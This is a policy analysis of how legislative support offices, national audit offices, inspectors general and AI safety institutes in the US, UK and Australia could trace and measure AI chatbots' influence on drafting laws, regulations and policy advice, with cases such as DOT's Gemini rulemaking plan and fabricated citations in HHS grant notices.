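FiscalNote sells PolicyNote, a specialised product that tracks bills and helps to draft legislation. The company claims clients in all three branches of the federal government but hasn't disclosed which bodies use the product. Vulcan Technologies, a startup founded in 2025, offers a system that drafts proposed statutory or regulatory text with citations. Virginia's governor ordered state agencies to use the company's technology to cut regulation. The Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, built its own tool. According to Bloomberg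 Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), it generates legislation that complies with a Senate rule on budget bills.

Prompt logs could be in several places. If a staffer uses an account that the House pays for, the developer will usually store the conversation for some period, and House administrators may be able to retrieve it, depending on the contract and settings. If she uses a personal account, only she and the developer are likely to have it. A company like FiscalNote may keep its own records, and the developer of the underlying model may have another set. When a lobbyist writes the prompt, Congress has no log unless he hands it over. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so journalists can't use it to demand logs from a member's office.

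Neither the Legislative Counsel nor CRS normally holds these logs. The Legislative Counsel's lawyers may have fragments, because a chatbot's answer that a staffer pastes into an email to them is saved in their document system. Comparing such a fragment with later drafts in the same system could be enough to show that the answer was adopted.

### The Congressional Research Service

CRS appears to have tested language models more than the Legislative Counsel has. The law requires it to summarise bills that reach the floor, but it had fallen behind and wanted to know whether AI could help. In its 2024 financial year, it produced 6,500 bill summaries and 75,000 custom responses to congressional offices, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*.

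The Congressional Research Service (CRS) tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Legis1, a political news service, reported that the models produced 3,000 summaries and that less than 3% met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Karen Donfried, the CRS director, gave the results to the Committee on House Administration in June 2026. When one member asked how AI could help offices answer constituents, she advised offices to come to CRS first, because she wasn't confident that AI models could produce accurate analysis. CRS is now considering AI for smaller steps, such as identifying which bills are going to the floor so that analysts can summarise those first.

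A summary could fail because it was incoherent or dwelt on the wrong provisions, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that the other 97% contained false statements. Some of the six models are presumably now out of date. Still, staff who ask a chatbot what an AI bill does are relying on the kind of output that CRS mostly rejected.

CRS cannot publish an office's questions, because Donfried promised the committee that "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS", but it should be able to publish totals here too. For instance, analysts could count requests to find a study or statute that turns out not to exist. If one request in a thousand were of this kind, CRS would see about 75 a year, enough to notice a large change but not a small one. Some of the false references would come from human mistakes rather than AI, so analysts would have to ask where the staffer found them.

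CRS could also survey staff about how they use AI. The 1970 law that gave it its present role lets its specialists write reports on their own initiative. First Branch Forecast cites a 2017 study of how the UK Parliament uses research, which surveyed 157 people, as a possible model, but also notes that congressional staff are discouraged from answering surveys and that CRS has often been timid about upsetting members. In 2012, CRS withdrew a report on tax policy after some members disliked its conclusions. It later reissued the report, having softened some of the language but kept the conclusions. A report finding that AI had written much of a prominent AI bill would probably meet stronger objections.

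CRS could monitor the tools much more easily. In the 2027 financial year it plans to spend 12 months comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot. It could include several dozen AI bills and have analysts summarise them before seeing the models' versions. The analysts could then count the obligations each tool left out or softened, and check whether it did so more often when the obligation fell on its own developer. Including bills from other policy areas would show whether the tools handled AI bills worse than others. This would test products that staff use, without requiring any confidential requests.

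### The four tests

| Test | House Legislative Counsel | CRS |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Very good for drafts; no routine access to prompt logs | Good for research requests; weaker for drafts; no routine access to prompt logs |
| Independence from developers | Good | Good, though it may become a customer |
| Technical capacity | Excellent on legal errors; little spare time | Experienced in testing models; needs more specialists |
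| Shared model dependence | Low at present | Likely to rise |

Congress funds both offices, so neither depends on a developer for money. CRS has asked for another $1.6 million a year, partly to hire five data scientists and AI developers and partly to pay for a more specialised and confidential model. The Library of Congress separately wants $5.4 million for an AI platform to develop and manage models for CRS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The platform would give CRS more control over its tools, but CRS might still depend on the same underlying models as others, because the Library could well start from a model that a large developer had already trained.

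The Legislative Counsel's low dependence on AI is partly an accident. The Insider reports that its lawyers lack access to the commercial AI tools that members and lobbyists use. This protects their judgement from those tools' slants, but it also means that they can't put a client's request into the same chatbot to see what it tends to produce. The office has set up a working group on its own use of AI, starting with legal research, so this protection may not last.

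Time is a more immediate constraint. By early 2026 the office had 78 attorneys, 58% of whom had less than ten years' service, and they already had a backlog. A small study would still be feasible. If attorneys spent 20 minutes on each of 400 randomly chosen drafts, the work would take about 133 hours over a two-year Congress. It would estimate the share of drafts with AI-written text to within about five percentage points, provided the attorneys could recognise such text. But a random sample would contain few drafts on AI policy, so the office would have to review most of those separately.

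Both offices have limited independence from the members of Congress they would observe, who set their budgets and are also their clients, so neither seems likely to publish a finding about a particular bill or member's office. If the House asked, the Legislative Counsel could still produce yearly totals on false citations and surviving text that nobody outside could replicate. CRS wouldn't need special permission to publish how five chatbots summarise AI bills, and it plans to run most of that test anyway.

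## National audit offices

Much US policy on AI comes from executive agencies, which neither the Legislative Counsel nor CRS oversees. Congress audits those agencies through the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has nearly 3,000 staff and has examined federal use of AI several times since 2023. Unlike the Legislative Counsel and CRS, GAO has a legal right to inspect agencies' records.

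### How GAO gets records

GAO starts an audit when a congressional committee or subcommittee asks for one, or when a law or committee report requires it, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so their committees could ask for an audit of how the administration writes its AI policy.

Section 716 of title 31 of the US Code requires agencies to give GAO information about their duties and activities and lets GAO inspect their records. If an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can write to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to reply. The comptroller general can then report the refusal to Congress and the president, wait another 20 days and sue.

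The exceptions are a serious problem for an audit of AI influence. GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. The president or the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, can also block a suit over records of internal deliberations by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. Policy drafts are usually deliberative, and an official's conversation with a chatbot about them probably is too. OMB also writes the rules on how agencies use AI, so if GAO audited those rules, OMB's director could block a suit for OMB's own records.

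The closest precedent is from 2002, when GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney to find out whom his task force had met while preparing the Bush administration's energy policy. A federal judge dismissed the case because the comptroller general lacked standing, and GAO didn't appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law that expressly authorises GAO to sue for agency records but left the exceptions in place.

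GAO may be reluctant to use this power. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke the law on withholding funds but hasn't taken it to court. That dispute is about spending, so it is only indirect evidence of what GAO would do about records. But WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports that Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has also said that OMB refused to cooperate with GAO audits.

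The companies that supply the chatbots may hold some of the relevant records. On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged, according to The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* reports that lawyers at Arnold & Porter have questioned whether the order covers requests from GAO. If it does, the administration could delay a request for prompt logs for a long time, because the order sets no deadline for its review.

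### What GAO has counted

A presidential order in 2020 told federal agencies to list their AI applications, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. Each entry in these inventories is a "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency uses or plans to use AI.

GAO audited the inventories in December 2023 and recommended that 15 agencies add missing information and align their data with the official guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published 19 months later, covered nine of those agencies, and the recommendations to all nine were still open.

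The 2025 report covers generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, at 12 agencies. At the 11 agencies with inventories, the total number of AI use cases rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and the number that involved generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Of those 282, 56% had not yet reached testing. For 84 of them, the agency had only identified a need and written down some requirements, and agencies were still buying or developing another 75.

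GAO also found duplicate entries and empty fields. It asked the agencies to check its list of generative use cases, but the Department of Veterans Affairs didn't do so in time. GAO judged the data good enough for a general overview, which seems fair, but a monitor shouldn't conclude much from small year-to-year changes.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, and all four agreed to start.

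Contracts are a promising source for the indicator on reliance on one supplier because they can show which company supplies an office. They sometimes also show who stores the prompts and for how long. But GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, and some of the contracts are older than ChatGPT, so the sample can't show how many policy offices depend on the same developer. GAO also found that companies sometimes brought AI products to agencies that had no specific requirement for them. In those cases, there may be no document stating what the agency wanted the tool for.

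Atkinson and O'Bryan noted that the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the public lists, which therefore omit offices that help write policy on military AI and on the government's most sensitive uses of models. However, GAO isn't limited to the public lists. For the purchasing audit, its staff worked with defence officials to review a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities.

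### Policy drafting in the inventories

The 2024 inventories had 11 topic areas, and none was for making policy. "Law & justice" covers law enforcement, border security and similar work. About 61% of the generative AI use cases were in "mission-enabling", which covers internal support such as finance, procurement and administrative tasks. That area also includes tools that improve written communications or summarise reports.

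A chatbot that helps to write rules could easily end up there. If the Department of Transportation drafted rules with Google's Gemini, as it has planned to do, the inventory might list Gemini once, as a general writing assistant, whether three people used it to correct their grammar or 30,000 asked it for policy advice. The rise from 32 to 282 therefore doesn't show whether the use of AI in policymaking grew.

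Since April 2025, agencies have also had to identify "high-impact" uses of AI and assess their risks before deployment. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on areas such as civil rights, access to public services or safety. A regulation can have such effects, but an agency could say that its officials' judgement was the principal basis for the regulation and that the model only helped with the text. Without drafts and prompt logs, an auditor would find it hard to dispute this.

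OMB could easily improve the inventory form by adding a question such as "Do staff use this system to draft or analyse rules, guidance or legislation?" GAO could recommend this, but given the nine open recommendations, it might wait a long time for action. The answers would show which tools policy staff use, but not which documents those tools affected. AI-text detection could partly check the answers by finding agencies that answer "no" but then publish policy documents with a lot of AI-written text.

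### An audit of the drafts

To track AI's influence on policy, GAO would have to audit policy documents as well as AI tools. For example, a committee could ask it to examine the 12 main AI policy documents that federal agencies issued in a year. GAO could request the dated drafts, the drafters' prompt logs and other agencies' comments, then interview the drafters about provisions that seem to have come from a model.

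The audit would probably take more than a year. GAO spent about 13 months on its generative AI report, from June 2024 to July 2025, and about 18 months on the purchasing report. Prompt logs may not last that long. If an agency's chatbot deleted conversations after 90 days and staff spent six months on a policy, the logs from the first three months would be gone by publication, and the rest would be deleted over the next three months. GAO would need to ask agencies to preserve their logs as soon as the audit began, and even then most of the evidence on older policies would already be gone.

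GAO must protect the confidentiality of agencies' records, so it probably couldn't publish an official's prompts. It could still report, for instance, that 4 of the 12 documents contained a requirement that first appeared in a model's answer. GAO normally sends a draft report to the agencies for comment before publication. This would give the officials who drafted the documents a chance to show that a requirement had an earlier source, such as a previous rule or a lobbyist's letter.

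Auditing standards require enough evidence to support each finding, so GAO could probably report a fair amount about AI use and adoption but little about whether AI changed outcomes. Its AI audits so far have covered only use.

### GAO's own models, budget and leadership

GAO is also adopting AI. Its *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, requires staff to review AI-generated content before it informs an audit, base it on sources that others can verify, and disclose it. On a scale from "foundational" through "developing" to "advanced", GAO rates its own progress as developing in four areas and foundational in a fifth, data and infrastructure.

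GAO's strategy covers commercial models and systems that GAO builds, but it doesn't name a model or supplier. If GAO used the same model as an agency to look for passages that the agency had taken from AI output, it could have the same blind spots as the agency. GAO plans to require documentation of any outside supplier's system that helps produce its published findings, though it still had to create the framework for this at the time of the strategy. If GAO published the documentation with each report, readers could check for overlap with the systems that the audited agency used.

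Congress provides nearly all of GAO's budget, so money from AI companies isn't a concern. MeriTalk reports that GAO asked for $860 million for the 2027 financial year, 5.9% more than the year before, and planned to use another $50 million in receipts. In June 2026, GAO re-established the post of chief technology officer. An audit of 12 documents would be a small project for an organisation of this size.

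GAO's independence from the White House is more doubtful. Orice Williams Brown has led it as acting comptroller general since 30 December 2025. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, for a 15-year term. A Senate committee advanced the nomination 8–7 on 1 December, but the full Senate had not yet voted, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. Critics object that the White House bypassed the commission of legislators that normally proposes candidates, and 540 former GAO employees signed a letter opposing the process. Ueland told senators he would be nonpartisan and not a "lackey".

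Eric Ueland, the nominee to lead GAO, hinted in April 2026 that AI could review executive orders, OMB memos and other policy documents to check that they follow the president's intent, according to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*. There is no evidence that OMB has done this with a policy on AI. If it did, a model's judgement could determine which passages officials rewrote, and GAO would be the obvious body to investigate. Under Ueland, GAO would be investigating his former office and an idea he had promoted. Career auditors could still do careful work, but many people in Congress might not trust a report that found no problem.

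### The UK's Consult tool

The British government uses an AI tool called Consult to analyse responses to public consultations. It says that Consult sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector, according to Tech.eu. A department could use the same tool for a consultation on AI regulation. The government's claim is only about speed, not whether the analysis was accurate or affected the policy.

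The National Audit Office (NAO) could investigate both. Under the National Audit Act 1983, it can obtain documents from government departments and examine whether they use their resources economically, efficiently and effectively. It may not question the merits of a policy's objectives, so it couldn't say whether Britain should license AI developers. It could still report on whether Consult had given ministers a distorted account of what the public thought about licensing.

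Geist couldn't tell whether models or civil servants had softened the experts' advice in Canada, because he had only the experts' reports and the final summary. The NAO could ask for the versions in between. Suppose Consult's output and the officials' summary both showed that 14% of respondents objected to the cost of a licence, but the briefing for ministers mentioned only "some concerns about implementation". The detail would then have been lost after the model's work. If Consult's output showed 6% and a hand count of a random sample gave 14%, the tool would be the more likely cause.

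The NAO could also have the department run the same responses through Consult again with a different model. If the reported share of responses objecting to the cost changed from 6% to 13%, the choice of model affected the summary. The NAO would still need the ministers' papers to find out whether it affected the decision. This would be easier if planned before a consultation starts, because the department could save each version as it went.

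### Australia's disclosure rule

Staff at Australia's Department of Finance must say that they used AI if material written by an AI system "significantly influences" a decision, including one on policy or advice, according to guidance that the department released under freedom of information law. The rule applies to policy on any subject, so it would cover the department's advice on AI.

An auditor could test compliance with the disclosure rule, but staff don't have to disclose routine drafting or summarising if a staff member reviews and approves the final content. Suppose an official has Microsoft's Copilot summarise 300 submissions on how the government should buy AI, checks the summary and relies on it to advise the minister against a new rule. The official could reasonably call this routine summarising, although the summary also significantly influenced the advice. Finance would need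 to say which part of the guidance takes priority before the auditor could test compliance.

Under the Auditor-General Act 1997, Australia's auditor-general can audit a department's performance and demand documents from it. The auditor could draw a random sample of policy briefs and compare each one with its earlier drafts and the author's prompts. Two reviewers would separately judge whether the AI content had significantly influenced the advice, and the auditor would check whether the author had disclosed it. If a sample of 60 briefs contained no undisclosed influence, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

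The auditor may be able to get staff prompts more easily than its counterpart in Washington. According to IDM's account of the March and April 2026 versions of the guidance, staff may use public tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only with non-sensitive information. For sensitive policy work, they need a full Copilot licence and must use Copilot in "work mode", which runs inside the department's own systems. If Finance keeps those conversations, the auditor can request them without involving Microsoft.

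Finance also has a register of AI use cases, but staff must register a use only if it involves personal, protected or classified information. An official who asks ChatGPT about published AI laws might therefore leave no entry. The department says it limits AI to low-risk uses, and the auditor could compare that claim with the disclosures. If dozens of briefs disclosed that AI had significantly influenced policy advice, either those uses weren't low-risk or the department's definition of low risk was too broad.

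This rule would require officials to judge whether AI had influenced a decision, while most disclosure rules require them only to admit using it. Officials could judge wrongly, and those who didn't notice a model's effect on them would have nothing to disclose, so the auditor should include briefs without disclosures in the sample.

### The four tests

| Test | GAO | UK National Audit Office | Australian auditor-general |
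|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Broad in law; weak if the White House resists | Good for documents that departments hold | Good, with a disclosure rule to test against |
| Independence from developers | Good | Good | Good |
| Technical capacity | Experienced in AI audits, but not in tracing text | Enough to check a sample by hand; may need help to rerun Consult | Enough to check a sample by hand; would need criteria for "significantly influences" |
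| Shared model dependence | Unclear until GAO names its models | Low if people read the sample | Low if people read the sample |

All three could obtain records that a university or newspaper would struggle to get. The Australian audit looks like the easiest to start, because auditors routinely check whether departments follow their own rules, and doing so doesn't require proving what the policy would have been without AI. GAO could do the most valuable audit because it could cover AI policy across the US government, but it would depend on the cooperation of an administration that has often rejected its findings.

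## Inspectors general

Most large US federal agencies have an inspector general, whose office audits and investigates the agency from the inside. GAO covers the whole government for Congress, while an inspector general's staff work only on one agency and are likely to know where it keeps its drafts. No inspector general seems to have published a review of how agencies use AI to write regulations, although the Department of Transportation (DOT) has given its inspector general good reason to do so.

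### The Transportation Department's Gemini plan

In January 2026 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that DOT planned to draft regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, more than 100 employees heard that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days. Writing a complex rule can otherwise take months or years.

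These rules cover transport, including aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. The case shows how an inspector could examine AI in rulemaking, but it isn't an example of AI influencing AI policy.

DOT had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, according to a staff member briefed on it. The rule had not yet been published, and no later source seems to identify it or show whether the FAA issued it. It is also unclear how much of the rest of the plan DOT has carried out. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, a legal essay from April 2026, still described the plan as something DOT was reportedly planning.

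The 80–90% figure is a presenter's claim as one attendee remembered it, and the demonstration was less impressive. Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency tells the public what it wants to change. But one staff member recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people have to obey.

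### Tracing a rule back to the model

If DOT's inspector general investigated the FAA rule, the most urgent step would be to collect the logs of every relevant conversation the rule's drafters had with Gemini, because the department or Google might delete them. If 12 people had 40 such conversations each, and each took five minutes to read, one person could read them all in 40 hours. The inspector could also use timestamps on the logs and drafts to test the 20-minute claim, since they would show whether staff sent Gemini's draft onward the same day or spent three weeks correcting it.

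The inspector would then go through the successive drafts, reviewing the binding text separately from the preamble, which explains the agency's reasons. In a 100-page rule, 92 pages might be preamble, and Gemini could write all 92 without choosing any of the requirements. It would have more influence if officials wrote almost everything themselves but accepted its suggestion that airlines inspect a certain part every 500 flight hours.

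Staff interviews could show where the 500 hours came from. The inspector should interview the drafters before showing them the logs, so the logs don't shape their answers. If a drafter cites an engineering study, the inspector can check whether the FAA had the study before anyone asked Gemini. Interviews could also reveal chatbot conversations missing from the department's logs, such as those on a personal account.

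Finally, the inspector would compare Gemini's answers with the published rule. Even if the drafters took the 500-hour interval from an answer, the prompt might have mentioned that an airline association wanted it. The inspector could run the prompt 20 times with that detail and 20 times without it. If the interval appeared in 18 of the runs with the detail and none without it, Gemini was probably repeating the association's request. This test requires the version of Gemini that the drafters used, which Google may have withdrawn.

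None of this would fully settle what the FAA would have done without Gemini. But agencies usually have to write down their reasons for a rule, so an inspector would often have more evidence than someone studying a bill. For example, an FAA memo written before the first Gemini prompt might already recommend 500 hours.

### The right to agency records

The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles an inspector general to all records available to the agency that relate to its programmes, including records of internal deliberations. Congress strengthened this right in 2016, and other laws now limit it only if they expressly mention inspectors general. OMB's director can block a GAO lawsuit over records of internal deliberations, but not an inspector general's request for them.

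If DOT can retrieve its prompts from Google, its inspector general can ask the department for them. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from companies, but most can't force people outside the government to testify. That could be a problem at DOT, because people who drafted a rule and have since left can refuse an interview. ProPublica found that the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump's return, including more than 100 attorneys.

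An inspector general also has little recourse if the department refuses to cooperate. In practice, inspectors general complain to the head of the department and to Congress rather than sue. The heads of a few departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, can stop an audit for reasons such as national security, but they must tell Congress why.

For AI policy, the larger gap is at the White House, where neither OMB nor the president's science and technology office has an inspector general. The Department of Commerce's inspector general could examine how AI shaped a rule on exports of AI chips. That could include reviewing any OMB comments in the department's files, but not the prompts OMB itself gave to AI systems.

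### The VA inspector general and Copilot

The most similar work so far concerns hospitals. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), examined how the department's staff use two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Staff shared 135 prompts with the inspectors, 79 of them clinical, according to TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools*. The inspectors could not measure how widely staff used the chatbots. Prompts that people choose to share are probably more respectable than average, so an inspector studying AI's influence on a regulation should get the full logs where they exist.

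VA also had no way to identify which records staff had created with AI, so it couldn't go back and check them for errors, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. An agency that drafts rules with a chatbot could easily have the same problem. VA's AI leaders had compared generative AI to a search engine, which the inspectors called a flawed comparison because the chatbots synthesise information. A policy official who makes the same comparison may see no reason to record a chatbot's answer as advice.

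The review took about eight months, less time than GAO's AI audits. VA OIG also issued a memorandum with preliminary results before the full report. Preliminary results would also be useful in reviewing a regulation, because agencies normally propose a rule and take public comments before making it final. A warning about a provision that nobody had checked could arrive while the agency could still change it.

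The VA inspector general's office also uses Copilot Chat. Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that it helps inspectors review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations. More than 50,000 VA personnel use commercial AI products, including Copilot Chat, according to Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026). This is a clear case of shared model dependence, but there is no evidence that it has distorted an inspection or that the office used Copilot in its review of Copilot.

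Suppose inspectors interview 60 officials about a policy, and five say they took an exemption straight from Copilot. If Copilot summarises the transcripts as "staff found the tool helpful for drafting", the inspectors may never follow up on the five. Finke and Casper found only slight partiality in OpenAI's models, some of which Microsoft uses in Copilot, so favouritism is probably a smaller worry than omission. The inspectors could avoid most of the risk of missing such answers by reading every response to the few most important questions.

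DOT's inspectors would be somewhat better placed if they used Copilot to examine rules drafted with Gemini, though models from different companies still share many errors.

### Fabricated citations in a federal policy

On 2 July 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced an audit that will check whether the department has set up the AI governance that federal and departmental rules require (HHS OIG, *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention policy drafting, but a court case soon gave the inspector general a reason to look at it.

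In June, HHS had published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required recipients to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body functions. Two counties and two non-profits sued over this and other changes to the programme.

Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* of 19 August 2026 that the notices cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" in question. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He quoted a sworn declaration by Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, that five of seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

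Cooper didn't find that HHS had used AI, and people also invent or garble references. The government's lawyers barely defended the policy, arguing that the short notice ruled out a full discussion, so the opinion doesn't explain where the citations came from. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) claims that he found HHS had built its policy on nonexistent citations. That is too strong, because his view was preliminary and the citations were a small part of it. He also thought that several requirements were too vague to follow, that HHS had offered no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere, and that it hadn't acknowledged how much it was changing the programme.

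*Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out the policy until a final ruling. It did not restore the grants HHS had already terminated. According to Crosscheck, nobody had appealed by 1 September.

The ruling concerns grant notices unrelated to AI policy, rather than a regulation, but it shows what a court can and can't contribute. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges ask whether an agency's decision was reasonable and whether the agency explained it. A nonexistent study can't support a policy, whether a chatbot or a person invented it, so a judge can reject the policy without learning which. Even at a full trial, the agency's official record usually leaves out internal drafts and would probably leave out prompts too.

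The HHS inspector general could find out whether the two invented titles came from AI. If a prompt log contained the titles and a draft from the next day cited them, that would show that the department had used AI and adopted its output. If the titles came from an outside consultant's memo, the inspector general would have to ask the consultant.

An inspector's findings could also matter in later court cases. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher 2026) argues that an agency may break the law if it merely proofreads a model's draft, because the agency itself has to reason about the decision. It calls such arguments reasonable but untested. A judge ruling on one would need to know how much checking the officials did, and drafts and interviews are good evidence of that.

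### Public comments that AI writes and reads

Agencies must consider public comments before they finalise a proposed rule, so AI could also influence policy by writing comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on an Idaho proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. His comments made up more than half of the total. In a test, people did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Weiss then told the agency about the experiment. Today's models could write far more varied comments at very little cost.

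An AI-written comment can be genuine. A truck driver might have Claude turn a real complaint into three neat paragraphs, and the agency would still have to address any significant point in it. An inspector general would do better to check whether the people named on the comments exist and agreed to send them, for instance by contacting a random sample of 200.

To look for influence, the inspector could work backwards from the final rule, because its preamble usually explains which changes the agency made in response to comments. If the agency received 40,000 comments and made nine such changes, the inspector could start with the comments behind those nine. The most interesting find would be an AI-written comment that introduced an argument nobody else had made.

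Agencies are also using AI to analyse the comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool that classifies each comment as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral. DOT uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Both examples come from *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report.

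AI-written comments might skew those tools' results in either direction. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' study rated the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs as more extreme, and a sentiment tool might do the same. But DOCKET found that comments written entirely by models seldom opposed a proposal outright, so a tool might count many of them as neutral. An inspector could test this by having a model rewrite 100 human comments without changing their positions, then running both versions of each through the agency's tool. If the tool gave different labels to the two versions in 20 of the pairs, the agency's count of supporters and opponents would depend partly on how people had written their comments.

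### The removals of January 2025

The president can dismiss the inspectors general who investigate his or her officials. On 24 January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Departments of Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither.

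Eight of the removed inspectors general sued, including those from HHS and VA. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the removals broke the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors because the president could give the proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. By that reasoning, the law can delay a removal and make the president explain it, but it can do little to protect an inspector general he wants to remove.

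Inspectors general also face financial pressure. In October 2025 OMB withheld funds from the council that supports them, and the website that hosts many of their reports went offline for a time. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* reports that inspector general offices in Cabinet departments are producing fewer audits and investigations as their staffs shrink.

All this could easily discourage an inspector general from reviewing AI in rulemaking. An inspector general who criticised DOT's plan would know what had happened to the previous one, and would be criticising a plan that Trump was "very excited" about, as Zerzan told colleagues, according to meeting notes that ProPublica saw.

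The offices still criticise the administration, however. In mid-2025 the Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason, who had been advising the VA secretary, as VA's inspector general. Her appointment raised doubts about her independence, but in a chatbot review the following June, her office warned that VA's efforts to cut bureaucratic oversight, in line with an OMB memo, may have created new vulnerabilities, FedScoop reports. This is only modest reassurance, because a review of patient safety is probably less politically risky than a review of how a rule came about.

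VA OIG lists that review as congressionally mandated. Congress could also require inspectors general to review AI in rulemaking. It could make their task easier by requiring agencies to disclose when AI has drafted part of a rule. *Don’t Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, reports that some legislation on AI in rulemaking was pending in May 2026.

### The four tests

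| Test | Inspectors general | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Very good for drafts and prompts within their own departments | No inspector general covers OMB |
| Independence from developers | Good, since Congress funds them | They buy AI tools from some of the same companies |
| Technical capacity | Good at interviews and tracing records; little experience with model output | Shrinking staffs |
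| Shared model dependence | High at VA; elsewhere it depends on which tools each office uses | Interview summaries could omit the same things as the officials' own summaries |

HHS looks like the best place to start. Its inspector general is already auditing the department's use of AI and could add a narrow, answerable question about where the five doubtful citations came from. The notices date from June 2026, so some of the logs may still exist. A Commerce Department rule on chip exports would be a better subject for studying AI policy itself, but Commerce's inspector general would need to request the prompt logs while officials were still drafting the rule.

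## AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models) could run experiments to measure whether conversations with chatbots change officials' minds. A prompt log can't show this, though it can show that a clause came from a chatbot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the most obvious candidate. It is the world's best-funded government AI body, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and it has already funded large experiments on how chatbots change people's views.

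### AI against expert persuaders

In June 2026, researchers from AISI and three universities published a paper comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The revised version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, and the results below are shifts in agreement relative to that group.

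| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
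| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted views by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. The debaters chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching tool showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

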